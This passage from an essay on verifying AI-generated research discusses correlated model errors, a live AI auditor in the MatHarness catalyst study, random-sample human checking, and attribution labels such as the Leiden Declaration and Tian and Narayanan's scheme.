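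AI systems also share mistakes more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Those models are now old, but this pattern gives no reason to expect the mistakes of better models to be more independent.

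Agreement between two checkers is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each gets 90% of such questions right. If their errors are independent, only about 1 in 240 of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If instead they are both wrong on 5% of the questions (an invented figure) and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, the rate rises to about 1 in 29. That is still better than the 1 in 10 for a single checker.

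A different type of AI checker may make the same errors as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised AI judges that grade work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised judge. The cause could be similar training, an overly literal reading of the criteria, or conventions that the human graders followed but never wrote down.

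Combining tools helps more when they use different methods, such as formal proof, exact arithmetic or statistical computation, because they tend to go wrong in different places. Rounding can make a numerical program give a wrong answer, but it doesn't affect a Lean proof. A Lean statement can contain an unnoticed default value for something undefined, which a numerical program might expose by failing to find a value. Eigner and colleagues call it an assumption that the tools fail differently, since even independently written programs are known to fail in related ways. Using different tools also helps only with errors in running the check. One AI system wrote all their formulations, so it could have misread a claim three times.

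Extra checks on one step can't make up for a missing check on another. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, describe an AI-generated proof about how much information can pass through a channel that randomly deletes bits. Exact and interval arithmetic supported the numerical part. But AI agents had audited one another's reasoning, and the human author wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan infer that nobody had completely checked the argument linking the numbers to the theorem, and treat the result as provisional. They rate a result by its weakest essential step, which seems right for privacy guarantees and experiments too.

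### Auditing while the research is running

An audit can also take place during the research. In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an AI research system from the company Prentis AI that includes a separate AI auditor. They used the system to study how molecules on a copper–zinc catalyst affect where the zinc sits. Events that trigger the auditor include a new claim, repeated failures, contradictory results, heavy spending on computing and an attempt to finish. The auditor can let the work continue, ask for another test, change the plan or the goal, reject a claim, return to an earlier state, or bring in a person.

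The system's draft paper claimed that formate, a molecule involved in making methanol, draws zinc to the surface on one crystal face of copper and drives it away on another. The energy shifts were −0.43 and +0.14 electronvolts, where a negative shift favours zinc at the surface. The auditor noticed that formate also covered the two faces to different extents, 0.19 and 0.08 of a full layer, so either the crystal face or the coverage could explain the result.

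The system then calculated more cases and found that, with little formate on the surface, the shift was negative on both faces (−0.65 at a coverage of 0.06 on the first and −0.12 at 0.04 on the second). It withdrew the claim and concluded that the crystal face determines the coverage at which the effect reverses. The new conclusion is more believable, though it rests on only two coverages for the second face.

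An auditor who checks the research as it happens can order a missing calculation before other work builds on the mistake. Someone who audits the finished paper may only be able to mark the claim as unsupported. This difference matters most when experiments are expensive or the original sample no longer exists.

The drawback of a live auditor is that it sees the research team's plan and reasoning, and may start to share the team's assumptions. The auditor in this system used Claude Opus 4.8 for its detailed audits, and the system also used that model at other stages. To make the checks more independent, the auditor recalculated important results with a second machine-learned model of the forces between atoms. This is better than rereading the same output, but both models approximate the same kind of quantum calculation and could share errors. Running the full quantum calculations was a stronger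 test. The quick models had suggested that most molecules barely affect the zinc, but the full calculations showed it being driven away from the surface in 14 of 17 cases.

There is only limited evidence that the auditing works. In a test on eight cases, the full system approved all four sound ones and caught all four flawed ones. A language model with no tools approved none of the sound ones and caught two of the flawed ones. With only four flawed cases, the system's true detection rate could still be below 50%, and a model that can't run calculations is a weak baseline.

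The advantage of auditing afterwards is that people with no part in the work can do it and others can repeat it. Sienicki and Sienicki want each review to record the exact version of the manuscript, what the reviewer checked and which tools they used. A live audit is worth having for long or costly projects, but it can't replace an outside audit.

People intervened 16 times in the MatHarness project over several weeks, including nine approvals at major decisions. Fei and colleagues counted interventions rather than hours, so we can't tell how much expert time the project took. Some of the decisions mattered a lot, such as one person's rule to discard any shift larger than 0.5 electronvolts, on the grounds that the surface had probably rearranged itself. The rule removed 8 of 25 results, and the figure of 14 out of 17 depends on it. Discarding results because they are large can bias a study,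 so someone who knows the physics needs to defend that choice.

### How much should people still check?

Eigner and colleagues think a person must decide what each claim means and be accountable for it. The 0.37 example is a good argument for this, because even better software couldn't recover the author's intention from a text that doesn't contain it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) goes further and recommends specifying who is responsible for verifying each AI contribution.

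A name on a paper doesn't prove that anyone understands it, as Nihar Shah's interviews with TMLR authors showed. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) similarly argues that disclosure can reveal that AI was involved, but not who understands the result and stands behind it. Naming a person is still useful, mainly because others can question them.

Others would trust a reliable workflow without inspecting each output. This fits reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief can count as knowledge if the process that produced it rarely goes wrong. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one existed, would support this view, because people could trust it without reading all of it.

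Someone first has to measure how reliable the workflow is on cases like the one at hand. Proof-checking kernels have a long track record, but most AI systems that run experiments don't. Good results on easy cases also may not carry over to hard ones, as GPT-5's answers about privacy guarantees showed.

A third view is that people should do less checking as automated checking improves. *AutoResearch AI* describes a scale from L0, where people do all the work and verify it, to L4, where AI does both. In May 2026 it placed most current work at L1 and L2, where people still verify the results. There is a good case for moving up the scale, because people are slow and miss a lot, as the reviewers in the DiscoveryAgent study did. In the MatHarness project, each technical correction a person made became a permanent rule, and none of the corrected problems came back during the run.

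As automated checks improve, the remaining errors will tend to be ones the checks can't detect, so a long series of clean reports is weak evidence that people can stop looking. InfoQ (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's researchers as saying that their mathematics system Aletheia, even with a built-in verifier, made more errors than human experts and tended to misinterpret ambiguous questions. Models have improved a lot since then, but an ambiguous question can still have two correct answers, depending on how it is read.

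These views can be combined. People can stop checking individual steps wherever a trusted program checks them better, as they already have with Lean proofs. They should still decide what the claim means, which in the best cases requires reading only a line or two.

#### Checking a random sample

Eigner and colleagues would have people first check claims with two readings, disagreeing tools or serious mismatches. This is a sensible use of their time, but a claim that every tool misread in the same way won't be flagged. People therefore also need to check a random sample of the unflagged claims.

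If someone checks 59 randomly chosen clean claims and finds no fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the clean claims are faulty, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Checking them at three hours each, roughly the pace of Shah's interviews, would take about 177 hours. The 5% limit holds only if the checker notices every fault. If they notice only half, it rises to about 10%.

Planting a few known errors in the sample would show how many the checker misses. The checker should also reach a verdict before seeing the AI system's, since it's easy to go along with a confident answer.

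### Who did what?

The most widely supported statement on responsibility is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) reported in August that about 3,000 people had signed. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls it "an excellent starting point".

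The declaration recommends that authors disclose their tools in a separate section of the paper and supply formal proofs where feasible. They should also actively look for the earlier work behind an AI-generated result, and say so if they can't find it. Only people can receive credit, and they alone are responsible for the paper's correctness and citations. The declaration also suggests that mathematical organisations could require people to describe the central arguments that automated tools produce. This may be its most useful idea, because someone who doesn't understand a proof would struggle to describe its argument.

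Tian and Narayanan propose more detailed labels. The table applies them to the deletion-channel proof.

| Stage | Possible labels | Deletion-channel proof |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | From F-0 (a person) to F-2 (AI) | F-0 |
| Finding the solution | S-0 (direct prompting), S-1 (long collaboration), S-2 (automated workflow) | S-2 |
| Checking the reasoning | A-0 (no complete check), A-1 (authors or collaborators), A-2 (outside expert), A-3 (proof assistant) | A-0 |
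| Checking the calculations | From N-0 (none needed) to N-3 (independently repeated or formally verified) | N-2 |
| Writing the paper | T-0 (mainly AI), T-1 (AI draft, revised by the authors), T-2 (mainly people) | T-0 |

They labelled 24 recent results in information theory this way. People had posed the problem in every case. For nine results, the public record didn't show who, if anyone, had fully checked the reasoning. The two authors chose the cases as illustrations, so these figures don't describe the whole field, but they show how little an ordinary disclosure can reveal.

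Neither Tian and Narayanan nor Eigner and colleagues would state what percentage of a paper is AI work. No common unit measures both a person's single remark, which may rescue a proof, and the thousands of lines of routine code an AI system may write. Eigner and colleagues would instead publish a short report of the collaboration. It would count the corrections the person and the AI made to each other that changed the next technical step, and quote the person's own words. For the 0.37 claim, it would record that the AI system proposed it and that a person chose its meaning.

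*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) would label the AI's role in individual pieces of text, because CRediT, an existing system for describing authors' roles, was designed only for people. Who verified a passage matters more to someone checking a result than who wrote it. Tian and Narayanan distinguish authorship from verification. If AI supplies a lemma and the authors check the whole proof, the lemma is still AI's contribution, but the proof counts as verified by its authors. A proof written by people doesn't count as verified if it relies on an AI-generated lemma that nobody has checked.
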